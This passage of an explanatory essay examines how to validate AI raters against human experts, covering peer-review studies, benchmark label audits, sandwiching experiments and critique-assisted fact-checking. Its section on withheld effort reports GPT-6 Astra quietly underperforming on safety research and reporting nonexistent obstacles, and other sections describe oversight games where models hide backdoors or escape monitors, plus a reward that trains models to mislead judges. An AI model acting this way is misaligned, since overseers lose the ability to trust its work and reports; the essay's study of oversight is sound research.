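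The last column of the table somewhat favors the AI models. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged almost nine. The study treats this cap as a stricter test for the AI, but a reviewer limited to five points can also leave out the weak ones. In total, the scientists rated 544 of the top-rated humans' criticisms as correct, significant and well evidenced, compared with 259 of GPT-5.2's. An author who wanted as many useful comments as possible would have done better with the top-rated human reviewer.

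The comparison of correctness is biased in the other direction. The scientist who picked the top-rated human had also judged that person's criticisms, and a scientist is unlikely to pick a reviewer whose points they have just marked wrong. This selection raises the top-rated human's correctness score. The AI models had no such advantage, since each of them reviewed nearly every paper. The midpoint between the best and worst human reviewers' scores is about 86%, which matches GPT-5.2's score.

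A second scientist rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed with the first on correctness 86% of the time. Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because most criticisms received a "correct" mark. The study's agreement figures imply that when one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other did so only about a third of the time, assuming both used the mark equally often. Random mistakes of this kind would normally shrink a real lead for the top human, so a shared tendency to mark down AI reviews would explain the lead better. The scientists had to say which AI reviewers matched the human ones, so they evidently knew which were which by that stage. They also had to mark a criticism incorrect if it was not clearly stated, so a sound objection might have failed because the scientist could not follow it.

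This study and King and Worthington's reach opposite results on errors. GPT-5.2 was wrong nearly twice as often as the top-rated human, while Claude Opus 4.8 was wrong a third as often as rapidPeer's reviewers. Opus 4.8 was released later than any of the three models in the Nature-family study. The human reviewers also differ, because King and Worthington did not select the best of several. The two studies also checked for different things. Subfield conventions were a leading source of AI mistakes in the Nature-family study, and a check against the manuscript is unlikely to find those. Both results may therefore be right.

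About 26% of the AI models' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper. The scientists marked 82% of these AI-only criticisms correct, compared with 84% of those a human had also made, but they rated the AI-only ones highly significant less often. So the AI models found real problems that two or three expert reviewers had missed.

The AI reviewers also tended to find the same problems as each other. When the study paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made essentially the same point, against about 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this may come from the cap of five, since any two reviewers are more likely to agree on a paper's main weaknesses than on its minor ones. The human figure is also uncertain because GPT-5.4 did the matching, and in a test it wrongly matched about 3% of unrelated pairs, which is as large as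 the human overlap. The study corrects for this statistically, but the exact ratio between 21% and 3% deserves little weight.

The direction of the difference still matters for validation, because a second AI reviewer who agrees with the first adds less evidence than a second human would. Three AI reviewers together covered 83% of the parts of a paper that the human reviewers had criticized, but only 46% of the specific criticisms. King and Worthington warn that relying on AI reviews could make scientific conclusions more uniform.

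### Tasks where someone can check the answer

It is easier to show who was wrong when a competent person can work out the correct rating from published rules. The benchmark MedCalc-Bench asks AI models to compute standard medical risk scores from a patient's notes. Its reference labels came largely from AI. GPT-3.5 matched patients to scores, GPT-4 extracted details such as laboratory values from the notes, and scripts did the arithmetic. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) audited the 1,047 test labels with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

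Gemini recomputed each score five times without seeing the original label. It could look up the scoring rules and run code, and the researchers kept its answer if at least four runs agreed or, in some cases, if three agreed and a fourth was close. Of the resulting 887 new labels, 220 differed materially from the original. In another 66 cases, Gemini found that the score could not be computed from the notes. Together, these cases make up 27% of the test set. One original label seems to come from confusing hemoglobin with albumin. Another was calculated using a correction for high blood sugar, although the patient's blood sugar was low.

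Three physicians then worked out the scores for 50 of the most contentious cases, mostly without seeing either label. Their answers matched Gemini's in 37 cases and the original labels in 10. Four leading models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against the original labels, and 16 to 23 percentage points higher against the revised ones.

The size of that rise is less certain than the existence of errors. Gemini's answers supplied most of the revised labels, so a model that tends to answer as Gemini does would score higher on them even where both models are wrong. The physicians also saw only cases where the two sets of labels disagreed, which is the same weakness as in discrepant analysis. A training experiment gives some independent support. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one on each set of labels, and tested both on the physicians' 50 answers. The copy trained on the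 revised labels averaged 51.9%, and the other 38.4%.

The audit shows a newer model outperforming an older one, with physicians as the reference. It doesn't show AI correcting doctors, because no doctor had written the original labels. Gemini and the physicians disagreed in 13 of the 50 cases. Because only one physician reviewed each case, nobody can tell how many of these disagreements were the physician's mistake. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians also make calculation errors.

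A test with planted errors needs no adjudicator, because the experimenters know where the errors are. In 2008, researchers gave 607 reviewers papers about clinical trials with methodological flaws added, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the flaws. The Polish news site Geekweek reports in *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* that Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California and colleagues have now given the test to 15 AI models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% of the flaws, and even the weakest found more than half. On 58 clinical trials published in 2026, detection reached 99%, which makes it less likely that the models had memorized the old test.

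The comparison is not quite fair to the humans. Nobody had asked the 2008 reviewers to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found a reason to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the same objection and added that an AI model will not stop looking. The models also had the benefit of reporting standards developed since then. And the detection rate does not count false alarms, so a reviewer who objected to every sentence would find every flaw. Still, these differences would have to explain the whole 69-point gap for the reviewers to be as good as the models. It seems very likely that the best models are better than ordinary journal reviewers at searching thoroughly for known types of methodological error. But the comparison did not include the best reviewers, given time and instructions to find every error.

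### Specialists who disagree with AI judges

The most direct evidence against AI raters comes from medicine. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 practicing physicians compared AI answers to clinical questions in their own specialties. Most of the questions were ones doctors had asked OpenEvidence, a specialized clinical tool, in practice. The physicians saw two answers at a time, from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.8, and rated them on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs.

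The AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, but disagreed with them about the rest. Ranking four systems on five criteria involves 30 pairwise comparisons. The correlations that Feng and colleagues report imply that Gemini matched the physicians on 22 of these, Claude on 19 and GPT-5.5 on only 12, fewer than expected from random ordering. A jury combining the three judges matched about 14. GPT-5.5 markedly favored its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, while the physicians ranked them last on all five criteria.

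GPT-5.5 was also the judge in King and Worthington's study. It was not grading its own writing there, so self-preference cannot directly explain the result. But the physicians' study is a reason to want human judgments on more than ten manuscripts to support the result.

It is natural to conclude that GPT-5.5 was wrong and the physicians were right, and on the question of its own answers that is probably true. The disagreement alone doesn't establish it. The two raters in the worked example, who were right 95% and 80% of the time, agreed on 77% of cases, and they would have done so whichever of them was the AI. A perfect expert and an AI rater that was right 77% of the time would agree just as often. An agreement figure treats the two raters symmetrically, so the decision about whom to blame has to come from somewhere else. (The ceiling that label errors place on scores applies here too.)

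There is some outside evidence here, but it is mixed. GPT-5.5's disagreement with the physicians favors its own answers, which is what a bias would produce. A model may also fail to notice a mistake in an answer if it made the same mistake when writing it. However, the physicians' accuracy ratings depended on length. Every system, including GPT-5.5, came out ahead on accuracy when its answer was the longer one, and GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may really have been more accurate, but the physicians spent a median of about two minutes on each comparison and may also have mistaken detail for accuracy.

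When physicians rated the same pair, their ratings were within one step of each other on a five-step scale only about three-quarters of the time. But most of that random error averages out over 1,156 comparisons, so it is only a limited defense of the AI judges. It matters mainly where two systems were close. On accuracy, for example, the physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally, so an AI judge that ranked them in the opposite order made no clear mistake.

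Noise in the physicians' ratings does complicate the study's finding that the AI judges were overconfident. Feng and colleagues base this finding on the AI judges reporting wider margins between the systems than the physicians did. But inconsistent ratings pull margins towards zero, just as an adjudicator's errors shrink the apparent gap between two raters, so an accurate, consistent judge would also have reported wider margins.

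The choice of physicians and questions could also matter. OpenEvidence ran the survey and emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed it. About half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller, but still present, among the others. Feng and colleagues discuss a previous study with 12 graders that found general-purpose tools ahead of specialized ones, using questions that had been submitted to a version of ChatGPT. Each study thus favored the kind of tool to which its questions had been submitted. Both results could be right, since doctors may ask the two tools different things.

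It is harder to argue that the experts are mistaken when they mark student essays. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper which found that AI tools typically give higher marks on average and cannot be relied on to indicate a student's performance. The standard for a 65 is a convention among a university's markers. An individual marker can misapply it, but an AI rater that is more generous than the markers as a group has the standard wrong. The higher average doesn't show how easy this error is to correct. If the AI adds five marks to every essay, the university can subtract five, but no single adjustment will work if the AI is generous mainly to weak but fluent essays.

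### Task by task

The clearest AI leads appear on tasks where people can check the answer without knowing more than the model, by applying a published formula or by planting the error themselves. This is unsurprising, because a lead is easiest to demonstrate on such tasks. On questions that depend on specialist judgment, a model would often disagree with specialists whether or not it had overtaken them, so the data would look much the same.

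| Task | Who is ahead | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Finding planted errors in clinical trial papers | AI, by a wide margin over ordinary reviewers | The human reviewers had no instruction to find every error |
| Computing medical scores from notes | AI, compared with older AI-derived labels; unclear compared with physicians | One physician per case, and only 50 cases |
| Writing helpful comments on a draft | AI, in the opinion of GPT-5.5 and three editors | Nobody measured whether the papers improved |
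| Making only correct criticisms | The best human reviewer in the Nature-family study; AI in King and Worthington's | Different models and different checks |
| Covering a wide range of problems as a panel | Humans | The AI reviewers could raise only five points each |
| Comparing answers to clinical questions | Physicians over GPT-5.5, probably; otherwise unclear | Physicians' ratings varied with the length of the answer |
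| Giving essays the right mark | Human markers | A constant excess would be easy to correct |
| Deciding which papers to publish | Unknown | King and Worthington did not test it |

The entries that favor humans may also be the first to go out of date. The Nature-family study tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and by November 2026 Rust and colleagues were testing Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. A newer model could have closed a six-point gap in correctness. Checking this would again depend on scientists' judgments, and when one of two scientists calls a criticism wrong, the other usually disagrees.

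## How can this situation be tested while some experts still know the answers?

Before AI raters overtake every expert, researchers can study reviewers who know less than the model. Most people already know less than a good AI model about surgery or contract law, while some specialists still know more. An experimenter can ask a layperson to judge the model's work without a specialist's help, then use the specialist's answers to measure how often the layperson was right. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) and called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between the layperson's and the specialist's.

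### What each party may know

One of Cotra's examples is translation. Researchers first train a model to translate between English and French with feedback from people who are fluent in both. They then try to match that quality with feedback only from people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. In another example, people who cannot program provide the feedback instead of software engineers.

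| Party | Job in the experiment | Counterpart in adjudication | Restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | Get reliable answers out of the model | The outclassed adjudicator | No help from experts |
| Model | Answer and explain | The AI rater | Nobody may assume that it is right |
| Experts | Score the result | The missing reference standard | No part in the work until the end |

In the discussion under the post, Cotra endorsed a commenter's wording of the rule, under which no data from the experts may enter the training process. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the proposal into a research program and ran its first experiment. Their version also bars non-experts from using anything the experts have already written. If the non-experts could look up the answer in a medical textbook, their success would be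 poor evidence about questions that no textbook covers.

To succeed, the non-experts have to do about as well as experts would have done with the same model, and they need good reason to believe they have. When they fall short, the researchers change the method and try again. The eventual aim is a method that works the first time, because when no human reviewer is better informed than the model, there is no expert to point out the mistakes.

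The most important comparison for validating an AI rater is between a person working with the model and the model alone. The person's gain in accuracy over the model is the share of cases in which they rightly overrule it minus the share in which they wrongly overrule it. If the gain is negative, copying the model's answers would have been more accurate, as it would have been for the health website. The website couldn't find this out, but an experimenter who has withheld an expert can.

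### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used a chatbot with 52 billion parameters that made frequent mistakes. They gave people two kinds of four-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many requiring specialized knowledge. QuALITY asks about short stories of around 5,000 words, which most educated adults could answer after reading for 15 to 30 minutes. To make the participants non-experts on these stories, the researchers gave them only five minutes per question, while the chatbot had the whole story in its input.

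For each task, five people answered 100 questions with the chatbot's help and then a different 100 without it. No experts took part, since the benchmarks' answer keys were enough for scoring.

| | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
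| Four people with model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the chatbot scored about 10 points higher than its best score alone on both tasks. Even when they pooled their votes, they scored 12 points below the expert estimate on MMLU and 7.5 points below it on QuALITY. The MMLU estimate is the benchmark creators' guess at how a committee of experts would score, while the QuALITY estimate comes from people who answered without a time limit.

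Two choices made the experiment easier than real adjudication. Bowman and colleagues excluded one participant from each task because these two scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model. Those scores made it hard to call them non-experts, but the researchers acknowledge that excluding them makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't help. They also revealed the correct answer after each question, so participants could learn which tactics worked. This probably had little effect, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted work.

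The participants' confidence is more worrying for anyone hoping to use them as adjudicators. The pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. Combined with the overall score of 78%, this implies that it was right on about 10 of the other 16. An adjudicator who passed only the cases below 99% confidence to someone else would therefore have kept most of the errors.

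### Answering what you know and accepting the rest

The participants described several ways of cross-examining the chatbot. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, to see whether the chatbot contradicted itself. Others asked for definitions before an answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. On QuALITY, participants asked for quotations and looked them up in the story. If these tactics produced the gains, people can judge the work of a model that knows more than they do.

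Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging pattern. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.52 messages when they answered correctly and 5.60 when they answered incorrectly. Each additional message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer, and participants were most accurate when they did not consult the chatbot at all. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern on MMLU, but neither the original data nor the replication showed it on QuALITY.

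Recchia and colleagues suggest that part of the gain on MMLU comes from a simple strategy in which people answer the question if they know the answer and otherwise accept what the model says. The message counts alone are weak evidence for this. People talk longer about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so the same pattern would appear even if every message helped.

The strategy could have been enough to produce the participants' assisted score of 75.4%. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right, for a total of about 57%, which is what people scored alone. If the participant instead accepts the model's answer to every unknown question, and the model is right on 57% of those, the total is 43% + (57% × 57%), or about 76%.

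The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72%, about five points less than people achieved. This is consistent with people doing some real checking there, but the calculation is sensitive to its inputs. If the chatbot was as accurate in conversation as in its best solo score, the predictions rise to 80% for MMLU and 77% for QuALITY. The calculation also assumes that people recognize exactly which answers they know, and that the model is equally accurate on the questions they know and the ones they don't. We therefore can't tell from the arithmetic how the participants worked, only that it is possible to score well above the model without judging any arguments.

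This strategy becomes less useful as models improve. Its advantage over the model alone is the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. In the MMLU calculation, the person knows 43% of the answers and the model gets 43% wrong, so the advantage is 43% × 43%, or 18 percentage points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it falls to about 2 points.

A gain of 2 points would still mean catching a useful 43% of the model's errors, but only if those errors are spread evenly across what the person knows and doesn't know. A better model is likely to make most of its remaining mistakes on questions that are also hard for people, where the person accepts every mistake. In the extreme case, the adjudicator defers to the model completely and the validation is worthless. In Recchia and colleagues' experiments, people assisted by the AI did no better than the AI alone on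 questions that participants could rarely answer unaided.

As Recchia and colleagues recommend, researchers can compare any proposed method with simply accepting the model's answer. They can also report results separately for questions that the participant could not have answered alone.

### Weaker judges and hostile models

Experiments with people are slow, and Bowman and colleagues' results come from eight participants. A faster design replaces the person with a weak AI model, which acts as judge and oversees a stronger but imperfect model. Researchers check its judgments against a trustworthy answer key. They can run thousands of trials and replace the judge with a slightly better one to see what changes. Several debate experiments work this way. The results apply to human adjudicators only if the same things mislead people and weak models. Some probably do, since there are signs of confirmation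 bias in language models too.

Another weakness of the first experiment is that nobody had trained the chatbot to mislead. Its mistakes were whatever mistakes it happened to make, and participants learned to expect them in arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. A harder test rewards the model for fooling its overseer. If *J* is the judge's score for an answer and *E* the expert's, the model's reward during training can be:

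reward = *J* + *α*(*J* − *E*)

The number *α* sets how much the model gains when the judge overrates its work. Suppose *α* is 0.5. An honest answer that both the judge and the expert score at 7 earns 7. A misleading answer that the judge scores at 6 and the expert at 2 earns 6 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, so the model learns to mislead even though the judge scores the misleading answer slightly lower. Training uses the expert's scores here only to make the judge's task harder. If the judge's verdicts remain accurate, the method has survived deliberate attacks and not just ordinary errors, though only the attacks that this particular model could find.

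### Tasks where experts still lead

All of these designs need a reliable answer key for a task that is hard for the model. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) aims to provide such keys for difficult questions in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language with very few speakers. Experts marked which of its worked solutions were flawed and, in most of the collection, explained what was wrong with them. The explanations matter because a judge can reject a flawed solution for a bad reason, perhaps by relying on a rule of thumb that fails on harder questions.

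The researchers then tested AI models from 2024 and 2025 alongside experts. The table gives the share of errors that each correctly identified.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% (one clinician) |
| Legal reasoning | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |
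| Surgical reasoning | 82% | 85% (three clinicians voting) |
| Lojban | 87% | 87% (one expert) |

No human expert clearly outperformed the best model on any of these tasks. Lojban came closest to the intended sandwich, because every model except OpenAI's o3 scored well below the expert. These models are more than a year old, so any lead experts still had has probably shrunk further.

The scoring may explain some of the human deficit. Several clinicians contributed to the medical labels, and the one who took the test might have had defensible reasons to disagree with them. The researchers also had a Claude model decide whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Low agreement between experts is a problem for sandwiching because the answer key may be less accurate than the model. The collection can still support experiments where a weaker model is the judge, provided the labels are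 right, since several experts working together with plenty of time can produce labels that no single expert could.

The row for arguments that reach the right verdict for a wrong reason is especially relevant to adjudication. Neither the models nor the experts were good at spotting these flaws. An adjudicator who accepts such an argument still gets full marks for the verdict, so an ordinary accuracy score doesn't show whether the adjudicator understood the case.

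### How the size of the gap matters

Sandwiching experiments usually test one judge against one model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, instead tried to measure how success changes as the gap in ability grows. They had AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to evade it:

- **Mafia.** Five villagers talk and vote to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
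- **Debate.** A judge reads an argument between two models and chooses a side.
- **Backdoor Code.** An auditor looks for a harmful malfunction that another model has hidden in a program.
- **Wargames.** A monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping its developer, while a third model narrates the events and decides whether it escaped.

They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating in a game is *G* and the Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is:

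*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one time in 11, or 9%. For each game, the researchers drew one line for Guards and one for Houdinis, relating this rating to the model's general ability. They measured general ability by the model's score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The two lines can have different slopes and starting points, so a 400-point gap in general ability need not be a 400-point gap in the game.

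Engels and colleagues used these lines to estimate how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step must succeed. Whether a chain helps depends on the game. If the game favors neither side, a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, while two 200-point steps each succeed 24% of the time and both succeed only 6% of the time. If Guards have a 400-point head start over equally able Houdinis, a single step across the same gap succeeds 50% of the time, and two 200-point steps both succeed 58% of the time.

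With the best number of steps, the estimated success rates at a general gap of 400 points were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The rates fell further for stronger systems. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge who picks sides at random would be right half the time.

To get these percentages, Engels and colleagues made the strong assumptions that the relationships are straight lines that never level off and that the links in a chain are independent. In the Backdoor Code games, even the strongest Houdinis did not succeed much more than half the time against the weakest Guards, so the 10% estimate appears to come from extending the lines beyond the models tested. The models were also play-acting deception on instruction, and in Wargames the narrating model decided the outcome.

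The results for individual games are more mixed than the headline figures. More capable models wrote working backdoors more often, but the backdoors that worked were no harder to detect. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge, while more capable judges were right more often. Stronger models were clearly better deceivers only in Mafia, where the villagers improved even faster. An adjudicator's chance of judging correctly therefore depends on the task as well as the size of the capability gap, and the people who design a validation procedure have some control over the task.

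### Do the results carry over?

Sandwiching requires an expert, but the situation it is meant to prepare for has none. Cotra replies that the expert only scores the result, so the non-experts work with the same tools and information they would have without an expert. If a method works in several fields, for judges at several levels of ability, Cotra sees no particular reason for it to fail when models go from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them.

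The argument is persuasive for small steps but weaker for large ones, because a much more capable model might produce arguments whose errors no person could find, and experiments on less capable models would not have included such arguments. Cotra suggests a partial check for models that have surpassed the best humans. In stock-picking, for example, researchers could give the same AI assistance to top analysts and to ordinary people, train one model on each group's feedback, and see whether the two models behave alike. If the analysts' model does better, the assistance has not made up for the ordinary people's lack of expertise. If the models behave alike, the assistance may have worked, or it may have led both groups into the same mistakes.

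It also matters how the researchers made the judge weak. On QuALITY, the time limit kept participants from finding the relevant sentence themselves. The chatbot's help removed that obstacle completely, because a participant who asked for a quotation could find it in the story and understand it at once. A general practitioner judging a dispute about statistical genetics, however, might have every relevant page and still not know enough to tell who is right.

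Researchers who withhold a text or restrict time can always find experts, because anyone who has read the whole text can supply the answers. A commenter on Cotra's post recommended this design as an easy way to obtain non-experts. But it tests whether a model can point people to evidence they can understand, whereas experiments with MMLU and Lojban test the case where people lack the knowledge itself, which is closer to the outclassed adjudicator's problem. Another commenter compared that problem to a business owner relying on a lawyer to draft a contract, and thought that centuries of experience had produced no good solution.

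### Honest mistakes and withheld effort

A judge who has learned where a model makes mistakes may be unprepared for a model that quietly does less than it can. OpenAI reported an example on November 4, 2026. Its researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra was abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when they used it for safety research. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that they tested this with pairs of coding tasks. The two versions in each pair differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like research on AI safety and the other like research on AI capabilities.

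Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden grading list in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference. Open refusals explain little of Astra's gap, which was still 5 points without them. The gap was 4.7 points after the researchers also removed runs in which Astra decided, in its written reasoning, to withhold help. It shrank to 0.75 points only when they removed every run with even a brief ethical doubt.

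OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research or hide its abilities. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI researcher who thinks a simpler explanation is that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" but does not want to refuse openly. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation. The motive makes little difference to someone relying on the work, though. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of these sessions as misaligned, and one project was stuck for days until the researcher switched to another model.

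A model that holds back during a sandwiching experiment can appear less able than the experts when it is actually more able. A judge who depends on the model's help may also get less of it on some subjects than on others, without any sign of the difference. Rating another AI model's misbehavior closely resembles safety research, so an AI rater might hold back there, but this is a guess because OpenAI tested coding tasks. Sandwiching experiments could test it by presenting the same case under two descriptions and comparing the model's ratings.

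In 2021, Cotra anticipated a more serious version of this problem, in which a model behaves well throughout training and causes harm once it is free to. Cotra conceded that sandwiching was not designed to uncover such a model, but expected minor cases of treachery to appear first and give researchers something to study. Astra's behavior resembles that problem at most distantly. But it shows that quiet underperformance can emerge during ordinary training, since the gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts.

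### What a failure means

Defenders of sandwiching can accept these differences and still value the experiments, because nearly all the differences make the experiments easier than the real case. The gap in ability is modest, the questions have answer keys, and the model usually isn't trying to deceive anyone. A method that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a model that knows more than every expert. A success is weaker evidence, and Bowman and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude from theirs that chatting with a model will be enough to oversee more capable systems.

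One important exception is a method that fails because the assistant is too weak to explain itself or find the right evidence. A better model would fix this, and Cotra expected that some projects would have to wait for one. Researchers can check whether this is the cause by repeating a failed experiment with a stronger assistant and the same kind of participants, on questions hard enough that the new model still makes mistakes. If the participants now catch a larger share of the model's errors, the first assistant was too weak. If the assisted participants' scores rise only as fast as the model's own, they are still accepting its answers.

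## Does an AI-written critique help an adjudicator who knows less than the model?

People can score well with an AI model's help by accepting its answer whenever they don't know the answer themselves. But an adjudicator who knows less than the AI rater needs help that lets them see for themselves who is right. An AI-written critique, which describes what is wrong with a piece of work, might provide that help because confirming a flaw can be much easier than finding one.

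*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from OpenAI. A user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir", which looks reasonable. An AI-written critique points out that someone could get past this check by giving another folder a similar name. A programmer who had missed the problem can confirm it in seconds, because "/safedir2" also starts with "/safedir".

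Some flaws are harder to confirm. The same critique includes a warning about symlinks (files that point to other locations), which a reader who has never heard of them can't judge. Confirming a real flaw is also easier than dismissing an invented one, because a single example proves that the check fails, while a reader who suspects that an objection is mistaken may have to work out that no example exists.

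### Early experiments at OpenAI

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the flaw they planted. Reviewers working alone found the planted flaw 27% of the time, while those who also saw up to eight AI-written critiques found it 45% of the time.

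Reviewers who see a list of critiques might accept bad ones along with good ones. To test this, the researchers asked the writers of the misleading summaries to check the criticisms that reviewers submitted. The writers considered 71% of them valid when reviewers had seen critiques and 73% when they had not, so the critiques led reviewers to submit more criticisms without noticeably lowering their quality.

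Saunders and colleagues also found that their models' critiques left out some flaws the models could detect. The models were better at identifying the worse of two summaries than at explaining what was wrong with it, and this gap did not shrink in larger models.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to review code. It caught many more planted bugs than human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each example. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's. They removed some of its mistakes, so the joint reviews contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's. This is mildly encouraging for adjudication, which requires rejecting false claims rather than finding new problems.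 But these contractors were experienced programmers reviewing short pieces of code, and the critic was a GPT-4-generation model.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested several kinds of help for human raters on a task where the AI rater was already more accurate than they were. The task was to mark 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot as accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It made 50 attempts at each sentence. The researchers discarded badly formatted attempts, then took the most common verdict as the rater's answer and the share of remaining attempts that agreed with it as the rater's confidence.

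The AI rater was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix puts the majority figure at 84.7%, which is still below the AI rater.)

On 280 sentences, however, the AI rater's confidence was 62% or lower. There it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI rater's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%. The gain from dividing the cases in this way is:

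gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI rater's accuracy on them)

The gain here is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. On the other 1,638 sentences, the reported figures imply that the AI rater was right about 92% of the time and the human majority about 82%, so using the human labels there would have lowered accuracy. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain on new sentences might be somewhat smaller.

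They then varied what people saw of the AI rater's work, using a separate group for each display. The table shows how often individuals were right on the 280 low-confidence sentences.

| What people saw | AI rater's verdict was right | AI rater's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI rater | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
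| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

People who saw the AI rater's verdicts and reasoning did much better when it was right and much worse when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. People who saw only the evidence improved when the AI rater was right and did no worse when it was wrong.

A likely explanation is the effort each display demanded. Someone who sees a verdict with reasons can agree immediately, but has to read the sources to find a mistake in it. Someone who sees only quotations has to draw their own conclusion, and the quotations can be useful even when the AI rater misread them. People also over-relied on verdicts shown without reasons but with a confidence score, which gives them grounds to trust a verdict but no way to check it.

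Warnings and higher pay did not stop people from over-relying on the AI rater. The displays warned that the information could be misleading, and Jain and colleagues also offered some participants double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. The offer made people without AI help more accurate on the sentences that the AI rater got wrong, but it did not reduce over-reliance among those who saw the verdicts.

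### How much of the gain came from practice?

When people who had seen only the evidence voted on the 280 sentences, the combined accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice, as well as the evidence, may have contributed to this rise. They had opened that round to everyone who had taken part before, so the second group had more experience.

A later round suggests that it contributed a lot. By then, individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. Their majority votes on the low-confidence sentences brought the combined accuracy to 90.3%, compared with 90.5% for people who saw the evidence. The full display, with verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

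The six-point rise in the table is therefore the best evidence that the quotations helped, because it comes from comparing different people who worked with and without them in the same period. That benefit may depend on inexperience, since a practiced fact-checker can probably find the same sources alone. A validation team would normally choose its most practiced people as adjudicators.

### The labels behind these results

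The reference labels in this study also came from humans. Three specially trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and the majority rating became its label. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before the results were available, Sophie Bridgers describes the arrangement as a kind of sandwich.

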